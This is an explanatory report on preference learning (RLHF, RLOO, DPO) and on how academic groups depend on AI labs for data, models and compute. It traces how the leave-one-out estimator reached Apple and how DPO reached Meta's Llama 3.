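# How academic groups and AI labs collaborate on preference learning: arrangements, adopted methods and independence

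## What is preference learning, and what do academic groups need from labs to study it?

Preference learning trains AI models on judgements about which of several outputs is better. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI named as ChatGPT's training method when it announced the chatbot in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text.

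University groups publish much of the research on preference learning. But labs, meaning the companies and institutes that train large general-purpose models for release or deployment, have the strongest models, the largest collections of human judgements and most of the computers. An academic who wants to study preference learning at a realistic scale therefore tends to depend on a lab for at least one of these.

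### From text predictor to chatbot

Training starts from a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, or with the kind of stray text that surrounds questions on web pages. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers word by word. OpenAI's published 2022 method for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, used on the order of 10,000 examples for this step. Supervised fine-tuning produces a checkpoint (the saved weights of a model at some stage of training) that replies to questions.

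The next step is to collect comparisons. The checkpoint generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from four universities and Google DeepMind, gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology and offers a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. The label records only that the first answer beats the second, not by how much, and both answers to a prompt can be wrong.

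A reward model then turns these labels into a score for any answer, including answers no person has seen. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

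P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the polite reply scores 2.0 and the curt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and 1/1.22 is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts an 82% chance that a judge will pick the polite reply. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. During training, developers adjust the reward model's weights to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual choice. That loss is 0.20 if the judge chose the polite reply and 1.70 if they chose the curt one, so choices the model rated as unlikely change the weights more. The formula treats disagreement between judges as noise around one shared scale, which greatly simplifies how people differ.

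In the last step the language model itself changes. Reinforcement learning has its own word for it, the policy, meaning a rule for producing answers. The policy answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without some restraint this goes wrong, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people and heavy optimisation against it rewards its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

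maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer generated by the policy π, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the checkpoint where this stage began. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution to this kind of problem: multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Take the two replies again, pretend they are the only possible ones, and let the starting checkpoint produce each half the time. With β at 1 the polite reply rises to 82%. With β at 0.5 it rises to 95%, and with β at 5 it only gets to 57%. For a real prompt the number of possible answers is astronomically large, so nobody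 can do the sum directly, and the algorithm has to work from samples. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same solution to train the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model.)

The early RLHF systems did this sampling and updating with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO needs a lot of hardware, mostly because it keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and a value function. Lambert describes the value function as an extra copy of the model that predicts, token by token, the reward still to come. PPO uses that prediction to tell whether an answer did better than expected. It trains the policy and the value function at the same time, and the policy generates new answers throughout the run. Two later algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, drop the value function and compare each answer with others sampled for the same prompt.

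### What a realistic study needs

To test whether a new preference method works, a researcher needs a capable starting checkpoint, comparisons of that checkpoint's own answers, a reward model (unless the method does without one), enough computing power for training, and an evaluation other people will trust. University groups lack some of these much more than others.

Getting model checkpoints is the smallest problem for academic groups, even though industry develops most notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, or 91.6%, five to collaborations between industry and academia, and one to academia alone. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art results, historical importance or high citation counts, so the list does not cover every model. But university groups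 can study models they didn't build. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024. Academics led 4,851 of them and industry researchers 1,425. The models researchers used most were Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Downloads don't give researchers the most capable models or a record of how a model was developed, and the developers of 80 of the 95 models of 2025 did not release the training code.

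Fresh comparisons are much harder to get. Models write differently, so labels on another model's answers may concern mistakes that the policy in training never makes. Data from the model in training, or a close relative, is called on-policy. *CroCo* (2026) tested its value directly on EuroLLM-9B, a nine-billion-parameter multilingual model. DPO on pairs of the model's own answers came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. When the pairs came from a different model, aya-3B, the gain over the baseline never exceeded 1.7 points and was often flat or slightly negative. The test covers only one pair of models, but Lambert reaches the same view from labs' practice of collecting preferences in repeated rounds, each on a recent checkpoint. If a group buys a dataset only once, the data starts to become outdated as soon as training changes the policy.

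Buying preference data in rounds costs more than most universities can pay. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as a smaller one. He says open research groups could not afford the budgets of $100,000 to $1 million needed after ChatGPT's release. Vendors also give priority to large customers, and their default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which defeats much of the purpose for an academic. Methods that use a judge throughout training add to the expense because, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out, every call to an annotator or reward model costs money.

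The usual way round this is to have another model judge the answers, which avoids paying annotators. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) did this at university scale. It took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, sampled two answers to each from the current policy, had a small preference model called PairRM choose between them, and trained on four A100 chips. According to Lambert, academic work finds that model-made preference data perform about as well as human data, yet the leading labs still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders can do little to settle whether human data are better, because as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

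A group can train its own reward model if it has comparisons, or download someone else's. A downloaded reward model was trained on other models' answers, so its scores can reintroduce the mismatch that fresh comparisons were meant to fix.

### Computing budgets

Most statements about academic computing are based on a survey by Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), published in *$100K or 100 Days*. In April 2024 they asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what computing they could use for a single project. The typical answer was four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) for days at a time, and the common range was one to eight. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Renting would not have helped much, because a machine with eight A100 GPUs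 cost under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

Fifty volunteers is a small sample, and their answers are more than two years old, though *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on them in November 2026. Newer counts from published papers suggest the same thing. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 35.9% reported one or two and only 11.7% reported nine or more. The median paper that year had 1,248 teraflops of rated capacity, the same as four A100s, a GPU Nvidia released in 2020. Papers with an industry author reported 84.8% more capacity than others in the same year, venue and topic. These counts are probably too low, since 65 of 140 first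 authors who answered Hao and colleagues had used more GPUs than their papers stated.

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI published an unusually full account of how it trained Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That is roughly 37,000 GPU-hours, or more than a year on four GPUs of the same kind. The preference stage needed far less computing, with 64 GPUs per job and about 18 hours for a full sweep of learning rates. One such job running the whole 18 hours would take twelve days on four GPUs, leaving aside whether a model that size would fit in their memory. A doctoral student could manage a run of that length, but developing a method takes more than one run. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing of the final runs, which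 would stretch the twelve days to somewhere between four months and three years.

How much a shortage of GPUs matters depends on whether the goal is citations or adoption, meaning the use of a method in training or running a model that a lab released or deployed. Chen and colleagues found that ten times the GPU capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank, and that capacity explained almost none of the variation after they controlled for year, venue and topic. Good work on few GPUs exists, but citations measure what other researchers read rather than what labs adopt. A lab has less reason to risk an expensive run on a method that has been used only on small models.

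Public money fills some of the gap. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. The National Science Foundation put $35 million into a permanent operations centre in September 2026, but its funding rate fell from 26% to 19% over the 2025 fiscal year. Some places do much better. A Swiss respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that a national programme has 10,000 H100 chips, a newer type than the A100, for the country's universities.

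### Evaluation

Evaluation is the easiest part to get wrong, although it looks cheap. Researchers usually report a win rate, the share of prompts on which human raters or a judge model prefer the new model's answer to a rival's. Judge models are affordable, but they tend to favour long answers. Lambert recalls a series of papers whose small models seemed to beat GPT-4, then among the strongest models available, on automated chat benchmarks but later attracted hardly any users. Scores are also noisy. When the Olmo 3 team ran the same models repeatedly on AlpacaEval, one of those benchmarks, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so a one-point improvement may be noise. A lab with a popular product can show real users two answers and record which they choose. A university group has no such users and would have to pay people to stand in for them, which raises the same budget problem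 as collecting data.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities should stop competing with companies at the frontier and instead act as independent judges of quality, provenance and reproducibility. This division of labour is reasonable, but the paper also notes that proprietary models are becoming harder for universities to examine or reproduce. Even to judge preference learning independently, then, academic groups need labs to give them access to their models.

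### Five ways of getting it

Academic researchers obtain these inputs from labs through five main arrangements.

Released data and checkpoints are preference datasets or model weights that a lab publishes for others to download under a licence. Academic groups can use them without contacting the lab.

An embedded researcher is a student or academic who works inside a lab, as an intern, visitor or joint appointee or while on leave, and has access to its internal systems.

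In a fellowship, a lab pays outsiders to do research for a fixed period with guidance from its staff, generally without giving them the access employees have.

A research grant is money from a lab for a project that the recipients carry out themselves, usually at their own institution.

API credits are prepaid use of a lab's models through its programming interface, without access to the weights. Compute credits are prepaid time on rented machines.

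| Arrangement | Money | Model access | Data | Computing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released data and checkpoints | None | Weights of released models | Released datasets | None | None |
| Embedded researchers | Salary or stipend | Internal models | Internal data, within limits | The lab's own machines | Lab colleagues |
| Fellowships | Stipend | Varies | Seldom internal data | Often a budget | Mentors |
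| Research grants | Yes | None as such | Whatever the money buys | Whatever the money buys | Students or staff the money pays for |
| API or compute credits | None | API credits: outputs only | Answers and labels the models generate | Compute credits: yes | None |

API credits let a researcher use a strong model to write or judge answers, which covers part of the shortage of comparisons. A researcher who wants to examine the model's internals, or retrain it freely with a new method, needs the weights and has to use a released checkpoint or get access through the lab.

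"Academic" also covers several situations. A professor on leave at a lab still has a university post, and an intern is usually partway through a doctorate. Fellows and grantees often belong to no university group. Some work for nonprofit institutes, some are independent, and some are between jobs. A tenured professor who loses a lab's support still has a salary, but a fellow living on a stipend may have no other income and may hope the lab will hire them next.

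## How can an outsider tell that a lab adopted an academic method?

Comparing the five arrangements requires knowing which academic methods labs went on to use. Labs train their models in private and seldom have to disclose how, so an outsider has to infer which methods they used from what they publish, what their staff say and whom they hire. Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest.

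### Evidence from strongest to weakest

The best evidence is a lab naming the method and citing the paper behind it in a technical report on a released model, as Meta did for DPO in its report on Llama 3. This ties the method to a particular model, and engineers have little reason to name an algorithm they did not use. Outsiders would need the training code to check the claim, and the developers of most notable models do not release it. Reports also rarely isolate what one method contributed. A lab may use the method in only one of several post-training stages, or change it so much that the original paper poorly describes what the lab runs.

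A product that offers the method is also evidence of adoption. If a lab sells a fine-tuning service that lets customers choose DPO, its engineers have built a working version and think it good enough to support. Some customers will deploy the models they train with it. But the service doesn't show that the lab trains its own models with DPO. The lab may have added the option because customers asked for it, and may use a better method itself.

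Staff also describe their methods in talks, interviews and blog posts, which may be the only evidence if a lab publishes no detailed reports. Outsiders know that Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in training Claude (asking for a bad behaviour during training so that the model does not pick it up as a habit) because Anthropic has said so. Specific statements are more useful. If an engineer says that the team used a method in the final training of a named model, that is nearly as informative as a technical report, but an engineer who says only that the team had good results with it may be describing an experiment that the lab later dropped. Confidentiality agreements limit what staff can say, so outsiders can't conclude anything from their silence.

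Hiring a method's authors is weaker evidence that a lab adopted it. The lab gains the people who know the method best, including its unpublished tricks. But a doctoral student with a well-known paper on preference learning is attractive to any post-training team, whichever algorithm that team uses, and may spend the next two years on something else. A hire is mostly useful for deciding whose later reports to read.

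A citation alone is the weakest evidence that a lab adopted a method, because researchers also cite work they compare against, reject or mention out of politeness. In its 2024 report on its language models, Apple cites the loss function that Meta used for Llama 2's reward model, but says that a different one worked better. An automatic citation count would still include this as a case of influence.

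### Labs that publish little

All of this evidence depends on what labs choose to disclose. Companies that release model weights also tend to publish long technical reports, because people who download a model want to know how it was trained. The documents that closed labs publish with a model mainly cover capabilities and safety tests.

A method that seems popular only among makers of open models may be just as popular among closed labs that don't disclose using it. Suppose six makers of open models and six closed labs use the same method, but five of the open-model makers say so and only one of the closed labs does. An outsider would count five open adopters and one closed adopter.

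The same bias distorts comparisons between arrangements. A method that academics developed on a released dataset is fairly easy to follow, because the dataset, the paper and often the adopting model are public. If an intern improves the reward model at a closed lab and then returns to university, the work may leave no public trace. Counts of documented adoptions will therefore make released data look better, relative to work inside closed labs, than it really is.

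Labs also rename the methods they adopt. A lab may combine two published ideas under a new name, and a search for either original name can then miss the result.

### Would the lab have done it anyway?

Even when a lab's adoption of a method is well documented, the academic paper may have had little influence on it. Labs employ many people who work on the same problems with the same mathematics, and several groups can come up with a simple idea within months of each other. A paper made a difference only if, without it, the lab would not have used the method or would have started later. Outsiders can't observe what would have happened without the paper, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

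Dates can rule out adoption, because a lab cannot have taken an idea from a paper that came out after its training run. Stronger evidence is a lab's version that repeats an arbitrary choice from the paper, such as an unusual constant, because its engineers then almost certainly read the paper. Simple methods have few arbitrary choices to copy, so they are the hardest to trace.

A paper can also influence a lab without supplying the idea. Engineers may have dismissed a method years ago and then try it because of a published test. Something like this seems to have happened with the leave-one-out estimator, which a university group published in 2019 in work on route planning. By 2024, Apple was using it to train language models.

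### The leave-one-out estimator

The estimator improves on REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. In REINFORCE, the policy produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the algorithm changes the weights to make that answer more likely, by more if the score is higher. These updates are right on average, but any single one is noisy. If all the scores are positive, even a bad answer becomes more likely whenever the policy samples it, and it takes many samples of better answers to cancel this out. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt, so that answers that score below it become less likely. PPO trains its value function for much the same purpose.

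*Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019), a workshop paper from the University of Amsterdam, describes a way to get a baseline without a second network. The model samples several answers to the same problem, and the baseline for each answer is the average score of the others. The researchers tested this on the travelling salesman problem, where the model had to find a short route through 20 places.

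For language models, the estimate of how to change the weights is

(1/k) · Σᵢ [ R(yᵢ, x) − (1/(k−1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ R(yⱼ, x) ] · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here the policy π has produced k answers, y₁ to yₖ, to the prompt x. R is the reward model's score minus the penalty for drifting from the reference checkpoint. The last term, ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), is the direction to move the weights to make answer yᵢ more likely. The square bracket is the answer's R minus the average R of the other answers. Its size sets how far to move the weights, and its sign sets whether yᵢ becomes more or less likely.

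Take four answers that score 2.0, 1.1, 0.5 and −0.4:

| Answer | Score | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| D | −0.4 | 1.2 | −1.6 |

Plain REINFORCE would make answer C more likely, because its score is positive. With the leave-one-out baseline, C becomes less likely, because the policy usually scores higher on this prompt. Adding 10 to every score would not change the last column, and if all four answers scored the same, the policy's weights would not change. Each answer's baseline leaves out its own score and depends only on the other, independently sampled answers, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average direction of the updates.

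The idea is older than the 2019 paper. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), a follow-up by the same three authors, credits it to a 2016 paper by Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende, and statisticians trace versions of it to 2014 work by Tim Salimans and David Knowles. Kool and his co-authors also remark that recent work on such estimators had not compared against this one, although its simplicity might often make it the better choice.

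### Cohere's test on language models

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, February 2024) applied the estimator to RLHF under the name REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and credited the estimator to the Amsterdam group. Five of the paper's eight authors worked at Cohere For AI (since renamed Cohere Labs), the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. The other three worked at Cohere itself. The research arm publishes papers much as a university group does, but this report counts its work as a lab's because Cohere owns it and employs its staff.

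Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF has little need for PPO's safeguards, which keep training stable when updates are large and erratic. Such updates are common when a policy is trained almost from scratch, but in RLHF the policy starts as a capable fine-tuned model that already puts most of its probability on a few sensible next words. They tested this by removing or weakening parts of PPO. Its clipping rule, which limits how far one update can move the policy, took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did no harm. Reward rose as they relied less on the value function's predictions to reduce noise.

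"Back to Basics" also questions the way PPO treats each token as a separate decision. The reward model scores only complete answers, so there is no real reward for a half-finished one. RLOO treats the whole answer as a single decision, so it doesn't need a model to predict rewards partway through.

RLOO saves memory by dropping the value function, one of the four models that PPO keeps loaded. (*Aligning to What?* (2025), a later paper on the limits of RLHF, puts the saving at two models, but it lists the other three as still necessary, so only one is saved.) At two bytes per weight, a copy of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes. A value function of that size needs much more memory, because PPO trains it and must store gradients and other running quantities for every weight. But RLOO must generate several answers to each prompt, which takes time.

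For the experiments, the team trained two models of about seven billion parameters, Pythia and Meta's first Llama. The preference data came from two public datasets, OpenAI's collection of summaries and Anthropic's collection of dialogues. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers from the datasets. The win rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Training method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
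|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The paper's best-known figure, a gain of 3.2% to 20.3% over PPO, is for vanilla policy gradient, a form of REINFORCE that still works token by token and trains a network to supply its baseline. The low end is 2.8 percentage points when calculated from the win rates. RLOO with four samples did better, beating PPO by 10.3 points on summaries and by 14.5 and 32.1 points on dialogue.

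These margins probably overstate RLOO's advantage. The biggest is for Llama on dialogue, where the PPO model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, or about a dozen words, against 60.6 for RLOO. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, which would widen the gap, and replies that short suggest that the PPO run had gone wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO is hard to tune. They also did not check the results against human judges. Length cannot explain everything, though, since the DPO model averaged 104.4 tokens and still finished 2.2 points behind RLOO.

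None of the trained models was a Cohere product. The paper shows that people at Cohere thought well of RLOO, but it is not evidence that Cohere adopted the method.

### From Cohere to Apple

Apple announced its first Apple Intelligence models in June 2024, four months after the Cohere paper. It listed a "novel" RLHF algorithm that combined a leave-one-out estimator with mirror descent policy optimisation, another way of limiting how far each update moves the policy, but cited no one in that passage. Interconnects' *AI for the rest of us*, a newsletter article that examined the announcement closely, took the leave-one-out part for a likely implementation detail of mirror descent. At this point, even a specialist reader could miss the link to RLOO.

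In the full technical report, published in July, Apple named the algorithm MDLOO, described its estimator as "similar to a recent work" and cited the Cohere paper. The reference list also included the 2019 paper from Amsterdam. Apple's engineers found that the estimator was crucial for stable training and that MDLOO was more effective than PPO in their setting. These results are useful support from a second company, but MDLOO changed PPO's update rule as well as its baseline, so the comparison does not show how much the leave-one-out part contributed.

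The influence on Apple's 2024 model for phones was indirect. Apple trained the final version on more than a million answers from a "committee" of its best models, some trained with reinforcement learning and others with DPO or simpler fine-tuning.

The clearest evidence came a year later, when Apple (2025) wrote in its next technical report that it had "continued to use" RLOO as its main RLHF algorithm, and that it applied RLHF to both the on-device model and the server model. The description of RLHF no longer mentions mirror descent, so the update rule may have changed between reports. In human evaluations across languages, raters preferred the model after RLHF to the one before it by 16 to 9. That result reflects the whole RLHF stage, including a new reward model and carefully chosen prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from RLOO.

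In 2025, Apple cited the Cohere paper for RLOO but not the Amsterdam group's 2019 paper. *Aligning to What?* also credits the Cohere team with extending REINFORCE into RLOO. Anyone who traced Apple's algorithm through these references would reach only a company's research arm and conclude that no university was involved.

Outsiders can be nearly certain that Apple used the estimator in 2024 and 2025, but it is less clear whether Apple needed the Cohere paper to do so. Engineers write "similar to a recent work" both when they have built on a paper and when they find one afterwards. Four months is a short time to read a paper, rebuild a training pipeline and announce the resulting models. The idea had also been in print for a decade, and Ahmadian and colleagues mention another group that had just proposed extra samples for the same purpose. Apple's later use of the name RLOO suggests that the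 Cohere paper did shape its work, perhaps by giving the team confidence in an idea it was already trying. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that Apple would otherwise have stayed with PPO.

### Apple's newest models

It is unclear whether Apple still uses RLOO. In June 2026 Apple introduced a third generation of five models, which it developed with Google. Its only statement about preference learning is that post-training included "multi-stage reinforcement learning". Apple promised a technical report for later that summer, but none seems to have appeared by early December. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a 2026 summary of the release, lists the specific training methods as undisclosed.

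Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, studied Apple's larger on-device model from the outside. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so he measured what the model read from storage, how much memory and power it used, and how it split text into tokens. He learned much about how the model runs and found that its token vocabulary is the same size as that of Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. But measurements like these cannot show which algorithm was used to train the model.

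Google's role makes the question harder to answer. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini*, Apple used Google's Gemini models for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Apple's models may therefore have learned some of what makes a good answer from Google's preference training, whichever algorithm Apple ran afterwards.

Apple named its algorithm in both 2024 and 2025, although its weights were no more open then than they are now. A lab can start or stop disclosing its methods without changing its training, so a gap in disclosure after 2025 does not mean that Apple dropped the method.

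### Who paid

A different company paid at each step. ORTEC, a Dutch planning-software company, funded the Amsterdam group's 2020 paper, which also lists it as Wouter Kool's second affiliation. It probably supported the 2019 work too, since finding short routes is close to its business. Ahmadian and coauthors name no outside funder and thank colleagues at Cohere and Cohere For AI for support, so Cohere presumably paid. Apple paid to train its own models.

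This history includes one of the five arrangements, because Cohere's experiments relied on downloadable checkpoints and on preference data that OpenAI and Anthropic had released. But neither Kool and colleagues in 2020 nor Ahmadian and colleagues mention any money, data or computing from Apple. Apple did not need to offer any, because both groups had published the formula, which takes a few lines of code. A lab that uses an academic method may therefore never have funded, hosted or even spoken to the people who invented it.

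## What have released datasets and model checkpoints produced?

Apple got the leave-one-out estimator from a formula that an Amsterdam group had published without any lab's help. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also spread as a formula, but its Stanford inventors tested it with preference data from Anthropic and OpenAI and with publicly available checkpoints. Meta then used DPO to train Llama 3. This is probably the best-documented case of a lab using a university's preference-learning method in its main models.

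### How DPO works

RLHF first fits a reward model to comparisons and then trains the policy to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single training stage can do both jobs. They started from the usual penalised objective, E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). For any one prompt x, a little algebra turns this into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

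where π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This π* is the exact solution given earlier, and Z(x) is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when the policy equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best possible policy. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real prompt.

The Stanford group got round this by solving the equation for the reward instead of the policy:

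r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same log Z(x), and it cancels. Everything left is a probability that a language model can compute. With the policy in training, π, in place of π*, the loss for a pair in which the judge preferred answer y_w to answer y_l is

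loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

An answer's implied reward measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the reference model is. Training raises this reward for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The group also proved that, in principle, the shortcut can represent any pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry formula can describe.

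In the example of the two email replies, β is 1 and the reference produces each reply half the time. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so both logarithms are zero, the implied chance that the polite reply wins is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the policy to 82% polite and 18% curt, the logarithms become 0.49 and −1.01. Their difference, 1.5, is the gap the reward model gave the same two replies. If 82% of judges prefer the polite reply, the average loss is lowest at this point. But if the dataset contains only one vote, for the polite reply, the loss keeps falling as the curt reply's probability approaches zero. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists overfitting to noisy data among DPO's main weaknesses, because there is no separate reward model to smooth out the labels.

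A preference pair changes the model's parameters more if the policy currently ranks its two answers in the wrong order. A gap of 1.5 in the wrong direction gives the pair a weight of 0.82, while the same gap in the right direction gives it 0.18. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could break down without this weighting. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. Meta later added a second loss term for this reason.

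DPO keeps two networks in memory, compared with four for PPO, and its policy generates no answers during training. Its loss takes fewer than ten lines of code.

### The 2023 experiments

The first of the group's three tests was artificial. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method achieved for a given drift from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of drift, higher even than a version of PPO that had access to the true reward.

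For the second test they trained GPT-J, the largest model in the paper at six billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures and DPO did not. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

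The third test was dialogue, with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies in the dataset, and it did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The comparison with PPO is weak in this test because the group used a PPO model that someone else had published, and could not find a setting in which it beat the base Pythia model.

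People also compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 respondents, sampling error is about six points either way, so DPO was probably ahead but perhaps not by much. On the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt mentioned concision and 47% when it did not.

These results were promising for such a simple method, but they left most questions about large models open, and the group listed scaling up as future work. Even at small scale, the lead over PPO was uncertain. When Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere later tried both methods on OpenAI's summarisation data, PPO scored one point higher.

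### What the Stanford group used, and who paid

Almost everything in these tests came from a public release. Anthropic supplied 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant, each ending in two replies and a label showing which one the person preferred. OpenAI supplied human comparisons of Reddit summaries and the GPT-2 Large model. GPT-J and Pythia came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the fine-tuned version of GPT-J came from CarperAI, another open-source group. GPT-4, which the researchers used as a judge, was the only model or dataset they could not download.

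DPO's reference model should be the one that wrote the answers in the dataset, but Anthropic had released its dialogues without that model, and Rafailov and colleagues could describe it only as large and unknown. They fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred replies as a substitute and included this workaround in DPO's general recipe.

The paper's acknowledgements mention no frontier lab. One author had a Knight-Hennessy fellowship from Stanford, and two were fellows of CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. A Stanford seed grant and the US Office of Naval Research supported the work, and a Stanford centre provided part of the computing. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had no say over the paper, which reported that another method outperformed PPO, an OpenAI algorithm.

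DPO's derivation needs no data, but the released data was important for testing the method. Without real human preferences, the paper's experiments would have covered little beyond film reviews. At the prices Lambert gives for preference data, a university group could hardly have afforded 170,000 labelled dialogues.

Other researchers were also trying to avoid reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists three methods from about the same time, SLiC-HF, RRHF and PRO. All three make better answers more likely relative to worse ones, but none includes the reference model in its loss, and RRHF still relies on a reward model to rank the answers. Labs would probably have had some simpler alternative to PPO by 2024 even if the Stanford group had never published.

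### Llama 3

Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), cites the Stanford paper on DPO and explains why Meta chose the method. Meta's engineers also tried algorithms such as PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following such as IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys requirements like a word limit. The report gives no figures for this comparison, but the biggest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, more than 60 times as many as the largest in the Stanford tests, so Meta showed that DPO could work on much larger models.

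This is stronger evidence of influence than Apple's use of the leave-one-out estimator, because Meta names the alternative it would have used. Meta also set β to 0.1, the default in the Stanford paper, although it could have chosen such a round number independently.

Meta took the DPO loss function from Stanford but paid for its own preference data. It ran DPO in six rounds, and in each one its annotators compared answers from the latest models. They marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and Meta discarded pairs where the preference was slight. It also kept a reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers for supervised fine-tuning.

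### Where labs still use DPO

Several developers still use DPO, now mostly alongside reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI used it in its models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025), and the French company Mistral used it in small models (*Ministral 3*, 2026). Other users include the chipmaker AMD (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026) and two Swiss universities and their country's national supercomputing centre (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

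| Model | Developer | DPO data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
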